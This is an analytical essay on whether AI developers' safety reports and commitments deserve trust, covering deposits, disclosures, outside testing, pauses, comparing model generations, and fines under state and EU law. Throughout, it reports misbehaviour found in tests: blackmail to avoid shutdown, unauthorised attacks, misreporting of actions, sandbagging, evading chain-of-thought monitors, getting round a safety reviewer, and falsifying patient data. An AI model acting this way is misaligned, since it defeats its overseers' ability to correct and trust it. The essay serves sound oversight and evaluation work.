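A developer might deposit money when it declares a model safe, and lose it if a serious fault emerges that it knew about and didn't disclose. If such a fault has a 30% chance of coming out, the deposit must exceed 167 for the expected loss to outweigh a gain of 50 from hiding it. A safe developer gets its deposit back, so holding the money for a year at 10% interest costs it about 17.

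The date a deposit is returned matters as much as its size. Patell and Guest point out that a state could wait to break its promise until it had its assets back. A developer could likewise benefit if its deposit were returned before a fault emerged. Holding a deposit for six months would have been too short for a fault like Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters.

In experiments with 1,707 American adults, Quek tested how all four kinds of signal affect people's beliefs. Participants read about a country that threatened war over a disputed territory, with no cost, a low cost or a high cost attached to the threat, and judged how likely it was to carry the threat out. Sunk costs, tied hands and instalments made the threat more credible only when the cost was high, whereas reducible costs did so even when the cost was low.

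These participants were judging threats between imaginary countries, so the result may not hold for safety claims. If it does, it supports using deposits but also gives a reason for caution, because a small deposit might win readers' trust even though an unsafe developer would willingly risk losing it. Readers should compare the deposit with what the developer stands to gain from the release, and with the chance that a fault would be discovered in time.

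### Long reports when writing is cheap

Anthropic published 120 pages with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral*. Eleven months later, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview had 244 pages, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. The length of a report is weak evidence of serious work. A developer with an unsafe model has most of the same reasons to write a long one, since customers expect it and some laws require it.

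Length could still have distinguished safe developers from unsafe ones if inventing a long, consistent account of testing were much harder than describing real tests. Suppose a long, convincing report takes a safe developer 20 units of effort and an unsafe one 60, and each would spend up to 50 to be believed. Only the safe developer writes it. If AI halves the effort, to 10 and 30, both write it, and its length no longer distinguishes them.

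Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that a signal keeps some of its power when AI halves the effort it takes both safe and unsafe developers, because it still takes an unsafe developer more. In this example, the signal would still work where being believed is worth between 10 and 30. If AI makes the report equally easy for both, the signal no longer works, however much being believed is worth. A safe developer could restore the original effort by writing twice as much, but hardly anyone reads all of a 30,000-word card already.

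Honest senders can lose from this even though AI saves them work. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives an example about letters of recommendation. Half of the students are strong and the rest are typical. A professor knows which are which and gains more from placing a strong student, but writing a strong letter lowers the professor's payoff by 4. In the equilibrium where letters affect hiring, the professor writes strong letters for all the strong students and half of the typical ones, and employers hire two thirds of the students with strong letters.

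Now AI cuts the effort of writing a strong letter from 4 to 1. If employers kept hiring as before, the professor would write strong letters for every typical student. In the new equilibrium, employers hire only one in six students with a strong letter, which makes the letter just unattractive enough to keep half of the typical students from getting one. A strong letter is as accurate as before, but employers act on it much less often. The professor's average gain falls from 1.33 to 0.33 because the professor can't prove that a letter was written without AI.

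Safety reports could lose their value as signals in the same way. A developer that spent months on careful documentation may get little credit for it, because readers know that a rival could have produced something similar in a week. Good prose and a professional layout are even weaker evidence than length, since AI can generate both with almost no effort.

Readers can ask for evidence that is harder to imitate. Wojtowicz and DeDeo write that people can prove what is in their minds by doing something that would be nearly impossible without the relevant knowledge, such as answering unexpected questions. In a live meeting, a reader could ask the people who ran a test reported in the system card why certain runs failed and what they changed afterwards. Written questions would work less well, because AI could draft the answers.

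Making safety reports easier to write does no harm where outsiders can rerun the tests, because an honest report takes less work but a false score is no easier to defend.

### Publishing bad news

Some developers publish findings that make their own models look bad. The system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of test scenarios in which it was about to be shut down. Green writes that the finding caused worldwide alarm only nine months later, well after the model went on sale, so it can't have done much to hurt the launch.

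Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 also contained uncomfortable findings. According to the blog post *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, the model's misaligned behaviour increased when researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented its awareness of being tested, and the model was better than its predecessors at hiding such behaviour from oversight systems. The post criticises Anthropic for releasing the model despite having published these findings.

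That complaint is partly unfair, because a worrying finding doesn't necessarily mean a model is too dangerous to release. But it does bear on how much the disclosure harmed the developer. Another critic argued in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* that Anthropic's process for judging safety was breaking down. The same post agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6, called it the best model available and recommended it for daily use. If even critical readers keep using the product, publishing the findings does the developer little harm.

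A developer with an unsafe model could therefore copy this signal by publishing a few strange results from contrived tests and leaving out the ones that would stop customers from buying. It might also publish the strange results to protect itself against later accusations of concealment, or because a story about a scheming AI makes the product sound powerful.

A disclosed finding is better evidence of safety if disclosing it would harm an unsafe developer more than a safe one. Admitting a safeguard failure might do this if it led customers to cancel contracts or if the developer's own rules then required it to delay a launch.

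### Letting outsiders test before release

Outside testing comes closest to the worked example, because the harm to the developer depends on what the testers find. OpenAI let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes created false identities to deceive developers, and in some runs it identified an action as out of bounds and took it anyway.

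AISI ran these tests in simulation, without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and warned that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. The figures don't measure how often the released product would do this, but they show that the testers could find an embarrassing fault, which the signal requires.

For outside testing to work as a signal, a bad finding must also hurt the developer enough. In the worked example, if testers catch 70% of unsafe models but the developer loses less than about 57 from a finding, unsafe developers will open up too. OpenAI released Astra despite what AISI found. That may have been reasonable, given the safeguards, but rivals could conclude that they can still launch after a bad result from outside testers.

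A developer may also have selfish reasons to invite outside testers. The testers bring skills it lacks, and cooperating with a government institute may win goodwill from regulators. An unsafe developer could get the same benefits with less risk by choosing lenient testers or giving them only a few days with the model. So a reader should ask who chose the testers, how long they had, how often they find planted faults, and whether they can publish without permission. If those answers are good, outside testing is the hardest of these signals for an unsafe developer to copy.

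### Pauses and withheld models

A pause or a withheld model is evidence more about the developer than about the model. It can show that a company will give up money for safety, but only if a less careful company would have gone ahead.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. It gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare before other developers had similar models. Anthropic gave up general sales, which a company indifferent to misuse would probably have wanted. But it kept its partners' business, and calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises its abilities. The blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares Mythos with GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld as too dangerous in 2019 and then released in stages that year. If withholding a model usually means a delay of a few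 months, the developer gives up much less revenue than it first appears to.

Readers should also check whether the company acted by choice. In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before sharing Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with certain users. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the government used this authority to take a model offline. The withdrawal is not evidence of how cautious Anthropic is, since a careless company would have received the same order.

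OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test, because no authority is known to have ordered it. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. In internal tests, the model misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor, and sometimes acted without permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

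OpenAI lost a launch and any sales the improvements would have brought, but it kept the work. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), it planned to train the same base further and build new GPT-6 models from it. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and the company published a system card for GPT-6.2 before the end of the year.

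A careless developer might also have held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for commercial reasons. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* notes that the model was less reliable when explaining what it had done during a task. That is a safety problem, but businesses also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its work.

Suppose launching now rather than waiting for an improved version is worth 20 to a developer, and a public incident would cost it 50. A company that cares only about profit would launch if the chance of an incident were 30%, because the expected loss would be 15, but would wait if the chance were 50%, because the expected loss would be 25. OpenAI was under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in and for an experimental model that had accessed an Australian health database, so another incident would have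 been unusually expensive. The decision to wait was probably good for users, but it is only modest evidence that OpenAI would put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict.

OpenAI's training pause in September probably cost more. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A careless company might have fixed the gap and carried on. But OpenAI also had other reasons to pause, since it needed to regain control of its systems and to reassure regulators and customers after a summer of incidents.

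Anthropic says no security incident prompted its six-week training delay in November, which makes the delay harder to explain as damage control. It could have been a message to investors, although the rise in the share price doesn't prove that. If investors reward a pause, a careless company also has a reason to announce one.

Training pauses are also high in what Rosenstock calls fakeability, which is how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. Outsiders can see whether a model has launched, but not whether a company has stopped training. It could pause one project and move the computing power to another. To make a pause more credible, a developer could say in advance what would have to change before training resumed, and let an outside body check its computing records. An unsafe developer copying the signal would then have to give up the training time too.

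## Keeping the results of successive models comparable

A developer can publish two honest safety reports in a row and still leave readers unable to tell which model is safer. The reports may describe different tests, the same test under different conditions, or a model that differs slightly from the one released. To judge whether model N+1 is safer than model N, a reader needs to know whether the developer tested both in the same way, which models it tested, and whether the gap between their scores is larger than chance would produce. Worked examples that don't name a real model use illustrative numbers.

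### Match the test conditions

Campsie and colleagues found that developers reporting the same benchmark may use different subsets of its tasks, different software around the model or different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives enough detail to show how much these choices matter.

In one test, OpenAI placed models in simulated workplaces and counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. The rate was 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and 3.4% for Astra. OpenAI then gave both models a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, a policy that is included by default for real users, and the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. Astra's rate was less than a fifth of the older model's without the policy, but more than a third with it. The UK's AI Security Institute saw a larger effect from wording. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment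 in 60 of 499 simulated runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Scoring rules can change which model ranks higher. On a test of answers to clinicians' questions, GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, scored 4.6 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI adjusted for the length of the answers, GPT-6 Sol was 0.3 points ahead.

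One old model can therefore have several scores on what looks like the same test. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives models extremely hard hacking exercises and plants a tempting shortcut outside the authorised target. According to the card, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what appears to be the same test, perhaps at a different effort setting. Less than three weeks later, Sol's score on a slightly revised version was 59.6%. Astra scored zero each time, so it did better than Sol whichever figure was used. But if Astra had scored 52%, it would have looked worse than Sol against the 48% figure and better against the other two.

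Comparisons between models also depend on where the test questions came from. OpenAI built some of its tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it created jailbreak prompts by instructing attacker models to break past GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of one set of jailbreak prompts about biology, while Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI warns that older models are expected to score low on these tests. If two equally safe models each fail 10% of all prompts and their failures are unrelated, then on a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model will fail almost everything and the new one about 10%.

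Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, measured this effect in Gemma, Google's family of open models. An automated search evolved a varied set of attacks against each generation. The share of attacks that drew a harmful answer from the model they were evolved against was 19.0% for Gemma 2 and 33.7% for Gemma 3. But attacks evolved against other generations worked on Gemma 3 less than 7% of the time. A tester who reused Gemma 2's attacks on Gemma 3 would therefore have reported a large improvement where a fresh search found a decline. A fair comparison of resistance to attack requires a new search against each model, with the same method and budget.

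### When a test has to change

Developers have to replace some tests because the tests become too easy for newer models or turn out to contain errors. Campsie and colleagues point out that replacing a test with a harder one interrupts comparisons between releases. The remedy is to run both the old and new tests on the previous model and the new one for one release.

| | Failure rate on the old test | Failure rate on the new test |
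| --- | --- | --- |
| Model N | 10% | 25% |
| Model N+1 | 7% | 18% |

If the developer had published only the old test's result for model N and only the new test's result for model N+1, the failure rate would seem to have risen from 10% to 18%. The full table shows that it fell by nearly a third on both tests. From the next release on, the developer can use the new test alone.

Running both the old and new tests on successive models is also useful when the results differ. If model N+1 does better than model N on the old test but no better on the new one, its developer may have trained it on something close to the old test, and the improvement may not carry over to real use.

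In September 2026, OpenAI reported results for an older and a newer model on both the original and revised versions of several tests. One test measures how often a model tries to get round a safety reviewer that has just blocked its action. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 5% of runs on the original version and 7.3% on the revised one, while the newer model, Astra, did so in none on either. Because OpenAI published all four results, readers can see that GPT-5.6 Sol's higher figure came from the revised test and doesn't have to mean that the model got worse.

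OpenAI also dropped two older tests of resistance to hidden malicious instructions because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. That is reasonable, but a developer should run such a test once more on the new model before retiring it, because a new model can lose an ability its predecessors had.

Published scores can also change after launch. OpenAI corrected Astra's health results 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the tests, and it removed one comparison chart to avoid confusion. A change log shows such changes, but readers who want to compare cards later should keep dated copies.

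### Confirm which model was tested

A developer can change a model after release by retraining it, adjusting its safety filters or rewriting its standing instructions. A silent update is a change that affects the system's behavior but that the developer doesn't disclose. After a silent update, the published results may no longer describe the system customers are using.

In *Silent Updates* (August 2026), Abraham and Bucknall examined how well outsiders could detect this. They used 29 questions about version names, change logs, safety evaluations and related matters to score nine companies that sell access to their own models. The average score was 44% of the maximum.

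| What outsiders can find | Providers, out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons across versions | 6 |
| A list showing which version each general model name currently refers to | 2 |
| The exact version that the developer evaluated | 1, in part |
| A way to link the model being served to its evaluation | 0 |

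In the study's OpenAI example, the GPT-5 system card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking". Customers can call a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't identify which dated version produced the results. At DeepSeek, the name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases. DeepSeek recorded these changes in its release notes, but a customer who watched only the name would have missed them.

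Anthropic came closest to naming the version it tested. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 says Anthropic ran the evaluations on the final released version, but some of the results on dangerous abilities are the highest found across several internal versions. Although reporting the highest result is sensible when judging danger, it makes successive cards harder to compare, because the highest of six results will tend to exceed the highest of two even if nothing else differs.

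A single rater scored the providers. A co-author checked whether the cited evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. I would therefore not read much into small differences in the ranking. The zero in the last row is more reliable, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. But that zero covers only public information, and a regulator with private access might trace a model that the public can't.

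It is technically possible to trace changes to a deployed model. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later check that nothing in it has changed. A code computed only from the model's files would not reflect a new safety filter or new instructions, so a developer would also have to give filters and instructions version numbers. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a significant shift in capability or in what the model refuses should require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour should require updated documents, and a change to a component such as a filter should require a public log entry within a fixed time.

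Until developers do this, customers can watch for changes by sending the same prompts at intervals. If a model refuses 95% of 500 harmful prompts one month and 90% the next, the drop is about three times what chance would typically produce. This shows that something changed, but doesn't identify what it was. Customers should read the terms of service first, because six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or have clauses against competing products that could be used to restrict it.

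### Work out whether chance could explain the gap

Suppose model N failed 30 of 1,000 test runs and model N+1 failed 20. The developer could truthfully announce a one-third reduction in failures. To judge the claim, a reader needs the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the difference:

√(0.03 × 0.97/1,000 + 0.02 × 0.98/1,000) ≈ 0.007

The observed fall is 1 percentage point, or about 1.4 standard errors. Two equally safe models would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.4 percentage points to a rise of 0.4, so the result is only weak evidence of a change. If the true rates were 3% and 2%, the developer would need about 3,800 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

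The calculation assumes that the two sets of runs are unrelated. If both models attempted the same 1,000 tasks, a reader can learn more by comparing them task by task. Suppose both models failed the same 15 tasks, the old one failed 15 others and the new one failed 5 others. The totals are still 30 and 20, but only the 20 tasks that exactly one model failed help show which model is safer. The difference between 15 and 5 is 10, about 2.2 times its standard error of √20. Developers should therefore publish one extra number, the count of tasks that both models failed.

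OpenAI used matched tasks when it simulated how Astra would have handled 54,218 jobs that employees had given to its coding agents. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even without knowing how many of the flagged tasks overlap, the gap is about 3.8 standard errors. A similar comparison for GPT-6 Sol produced 42 flags against 66, a gap of about 2.3 standard errors. Chance is unlikely to explain either result, especially Astra's.

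A large number of runs can be misleading if they cover few scenarios. Running each of 40 scenarios 25 times gives a thousand runs, but these may contain little more information than 40 runs, because a model that fails a scenario once will probably fail it again. The right calculation treats each scenario as one unit.

### Are newer models safer?

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison for nine families of models. Its benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which an AI agent's performance target conflicts with a rule. In one, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model changed the laboratory results of another 25 patients so that they would qualify. Each scenario comes in two wordings, and four AI models judge whether the agent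 broke the rules on purpose.

The researchers ran an older and a newer model from each family on the same scenarios. The rate of violations rose in four families and fell in five. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling the 40 scenarios with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating the difference between the two models each time. Only two changes were clearly different from zero. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5.

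If no family had changed and the nine comparisons were independent, at least one would still look significant about 37% of the time. Grok's increase is too large for this to be a serious worry, but GPT's is less certain. None of the five falls in the rate was clear, although the average severity of the behaviour fell clearly for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro. The results suggest that a newer model isn't reliably safer than its predecessor, but they don't show that models are generally getting worse.

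The scenarios are synthetic, and nearly half concern healthcare. The researchers used one agent design and a setting that minimises randomness, and no human checked the AI judges' scores. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in any scenario, but because the sample is small, its true failure rate across similar scenarios could be as high as 8.8%. The newest OpenAI model in the comparison is GPT-5.5, so these results can't confirm or contradict OpenAI's claims about Astra.

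In the Gemma study, the share of successful attacks varied unevenly across releases, at 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Mitra ran the search three times per model, and every run on Gemma 3 produced a higher rate than every run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but this is weak statistical evidence. In each comparison, the six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those put the three highest rates in one group, so chance alone would produce such a split 10% of the time. Mitra does not claim statistical significance.

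The study also includes a simpler test, which may be better evidence. Mitra sent 400 standard harmful requests to each model without evolving them, and 11.3% succeeded against Gemma 3, compared with 5.2% against Gemma 2. By the formula above, the gap is about three standard errors. This fixed set of requests revealed the pattern, although Mitra argues that fixed benchmarks would miss it entirely. The main weakness is that a small AI model judged the answers. A larger model reviewed 46 answers that the small one had labeled harmful and gave 34 of them the same label.

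An overall score can hide a decline in one area. Gemma 4 was safer than Gemma 2 on the whole, but the success rate of attacks asking for misinformation rose from 17% to 53%. The models grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters over the four generations, and the later ones could handle images, so the study can't isolate what caused any of these changes.

Mitra revised the paper in November 2026, withdrawing a claim of statistical significance and changing the definition of success. The first version had counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, harmful or not, which gave Gemma 4 a rate of 33.9%. A reader who compared that figure with the revised 33.7% for Gemma 3 would have concluded that the two models were equally safe.

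### Why the same score can become weaker evidence

Even if the test, its conditions and its scoring all stay the same, the results may be less informative for a later model. One reason is saturation, when nearly every model gets close to a perfect score. Astra resisted 99.79% of one kind of hidden-instruction attack, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test still distinguishes the two, because Astra failed about one eighteenth as often. On a related test Astra reached 99.99%, which leaves almost no room for a successor to show an improvement. Zero failures can also hide differences between models. If a model has no failures in 1,000 independent runs, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but two models with that result could differ greatly in how they handle harder cases.

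Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem. In the earlier testing example, an unsafe model passed only 20% of the time, so a single pass left readers 87% sure a model was safe. Now suppose an unsafe model sometimes recognises the test and always behaves well when it does.

| How often an unsafe model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Belief that a model is safe after a pass |
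| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 20% | 87% |
| 10% | 28% | 83% |
| 25% | 40% | 77% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% |

Once recognition exceeds about 17%, a pass no longer gives readers the 80% certainty they require, although the published result looks the same.

Recorded rates of test awareness are rising. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the maximum setting. These figures can't simply go into the table, because a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, or without writing that it has recognised it.

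OpenAI checked for the effect of test awareness by removing every task in which either model had shown signs of it, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. This is reassuring, but the check can't account for awareness that a model doesn't express. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

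Tests of dangerous abilities have a related weakness, because a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. Two of these are that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that a model that fails the test task couldn't do the dangerous task in some other way. A developer could restate these assumptions with each release and say which have become harder to defend. For Astra, the first clearly has become harder to defend, because OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform without detection when told to.

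Test results also depend on whether the developer can spot bad behaviour. OpenAI does this partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is often shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and contains less evidence of misbehaviour, and that Astra has more control over what it writes. Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests that instructed it to. It was also generally harder to monitor in ordinary tests, even when the monitor could see its actions as well as its reasoning.

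This complicates the comparison of Astra's 34 flags with GPT-5.6 Sol's 73, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that simulation by judging the chain of thought. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's. The true totals would then be about 91 for Sol and 57 for Astra, and the improvement would shrink from 53% to 38%. With Sol's rate still at 80%, the improvement would disappear if the monitor caught only 37% of Astra's. OpenAI found that monitors can recognise many highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning, so the correction is probably small for those. It could be much larger for subtle failures, such as deliberately poor work on safety research. A falling detection rate also weakens a developer's incentive to report honestly.

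The essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign. The available results can't settle this. Astra did better on many different tests, including some that OpenAI built after it finished training the model, and it would be surprising if hidden misbehaviour explained all of that. But a model that had become better at hiding misbehaviour would show many of the same improvements.

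OpenAI says that it will not let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it doesn't give a figure for the limit. A useful measure would be the share of planted violations that a monitor catches. OpenAI would have to test each new model and its predecessor with the same monitor, since a better monitor could otherwise hide that the models were becoming harder to monitor.

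## Adding audits and legal penalties

A developer whose customers would overlook a lie may still fear a fine. A fine adds to what the developer loses when someone exposes a false report, and an audit makes exposure more likely. Let F be the fine, measured in ordinary releases. At δ = 0.9, a trusted developer's later releases are worth 5.4 ordinary ones, so honesty pays if

V ≤ d × (5.4 + F)

V is the value of getting the current release accepted, and d is the chance that a lie becomes known before the next release. The numbers in this section's worked examples are illustrative.

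Suppose a release is worth five ordinary ones and d is 0.5. A developer that lies about it loses, on average, the value of 2.7 ordinary releases by risking readers' trust, so the average fine must cover the other 2.3. The developer pays the fine only half the time, so it must be at least 4.6 times the value of an ordinary release.

| Detection probability d | Fine needed if the release is worth 3 | If it is worth 5 | If it is worth 10 |
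| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21% | 8.9 | 18.4 | 42.2 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 4.6 | 14.6 |
| 80% | none | 0.9 | 7.1 |

The top row uses the earlier worked estimate of d. At that value, the fine for a release worth five has to be about 20 times what it would be if outsiders caught 80% of lies.

### How actual fines compare

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, keeps a fifth of it as profit and makes five ordinary releases a year, so each release is worth $800 million. Keeping this developer honest about the big release would take a fine of about $3.7 billion.

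A $1 million fine would be enough to deter a false report only if an ordinary release were worth less than about $217,000. SB 53's penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, whose releases are probably worth more than that. The act doesn't say how to count violations, so a single false report might count as several, but it would have to count as nearly 3,700 for the fines to be enough.

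The maximum fine in the EU is much larger. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same developer, 3% is $600 million, or three quarters of the value of an ordinary release. A fine of that size is still too small to ensure honesty at d = 0.5, but it lowers the detection probability needed for honesty from 93% to 81%, while California's maximum fine leaves it at 93%.

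These figures assume that every exposed lie leads to a fine. If only half do, the fine has to double, from 4.6 to 9.2 ordinary releases. If regulators wrongly imposed that doubled fine on 10% of honest passes, honest developers would lose almost one ordinary release per pass on average.

A power to order a model off the market would avoid some of these problems. If a recall after exposure removes half of the release's value, the fine needed at d = 0.5 for a release worth five falls from 4.6 to 2.1. The developer's loss from a recall also grows with the release's value, so legislators don't have to guess that value in advance. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, along with the power to demand information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

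### What the laws require at each new model

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, copy much of its wording. Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is optional, and developers who don't sign it may show that they comply with the AI Act by other means.

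| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| At each new model | Publish a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Same | Same, in machine-readable form | Send a safety report to the EU's AI Office |
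| Material change to the framework | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Send it to the AI Office with reasons |
| Who checks | No routine checker of published reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An outside auditor, once a year | The AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

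The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A system card can serve as the required report, so developers that already publish good ones have little to change. Smaller developers of these models must publish basic facts and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

The state laws leave the choice of tests to the developer. The developer must summarise the assessments that its own framework requires, so the law doesn't require results for tests the framework leaves out. The developer also explains in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

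A dispute over Google shows why that second choice matters. Google's framework promises an evaluation when an update materially increases performance. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that a spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied, and later said Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety promises, infers that the updated mode had been running on this newer model. If she is right, users had a new frontier model for a week without its safety report.

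All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The exception protects honest developers from fines for mistakes. Anthropic's February report listed bioweapon filters that were missing from some chats, and the exception would probably have covered it if the company had good reason to think the filters were running. But a dishonest developer could also use the exception as a defence by claiming that it believed the result it reported.

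California, New York and Illinois usually require developers to report an incident only if it involves death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if it hurt nobody, would have to be reported only if it fell under that exception. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

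The public will never see much of what the laws require developers to report. Large developers must send the states summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. This partly covers models that a promise tied to releases would miss, but the summaries and incident reports are confidential. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organisations, warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. A confidential report can still help a regulator catch a lie, but customers can't use it to decide whether to trust the next system card.

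### Employees who can show that a report was false

The earlier estimate of d used a 50% chance that outsiders who find a fault can show that the report was false. Employees can raise that chance, because they may have seen the original test results.

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the act, if those employees assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

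If these protections raise the chance of proving a report false from 50% to 80%, d rises from 21% to about 34%, and the fine needed for a release worth five ordinary ones falls from 18.4 to 9.5 ordinary releases. Protecting witnesses costs far less than doubling a fine, but the California protection doesn't cover every engineer who might notice something wrong. Employees must also report to authorities or to certain people inside the company, so readers may not learn of a lie before the next release.

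### How much enforcement to expect

By December 2026, California's law had been in force for eleven months and the Commission's enforcement powers for four. New York's law was about to take effect. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) traces New York's delay to a deal in which the governor signed the bill in December 2025 and lawmakers agreed to amend it, which they did in March 2026.

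There is too little enforcement experience to estimate how often a violation leads to a penalty. The first official evidence from California is due on 1 January 2027, when its Office of Emergency Services must start reporting annually on the incidents it has reviewed. The reports will combine and anonymise the incidents, so readers won't be able to tell which developer had each one.

The state laws might not last, either. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 overriding state AI laws without replacing them with any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If a developer thinks a law has a 30% chance of disappearing before a case ends, the necessary fine rises from 4.6 to about 6.6 ordinary releases.

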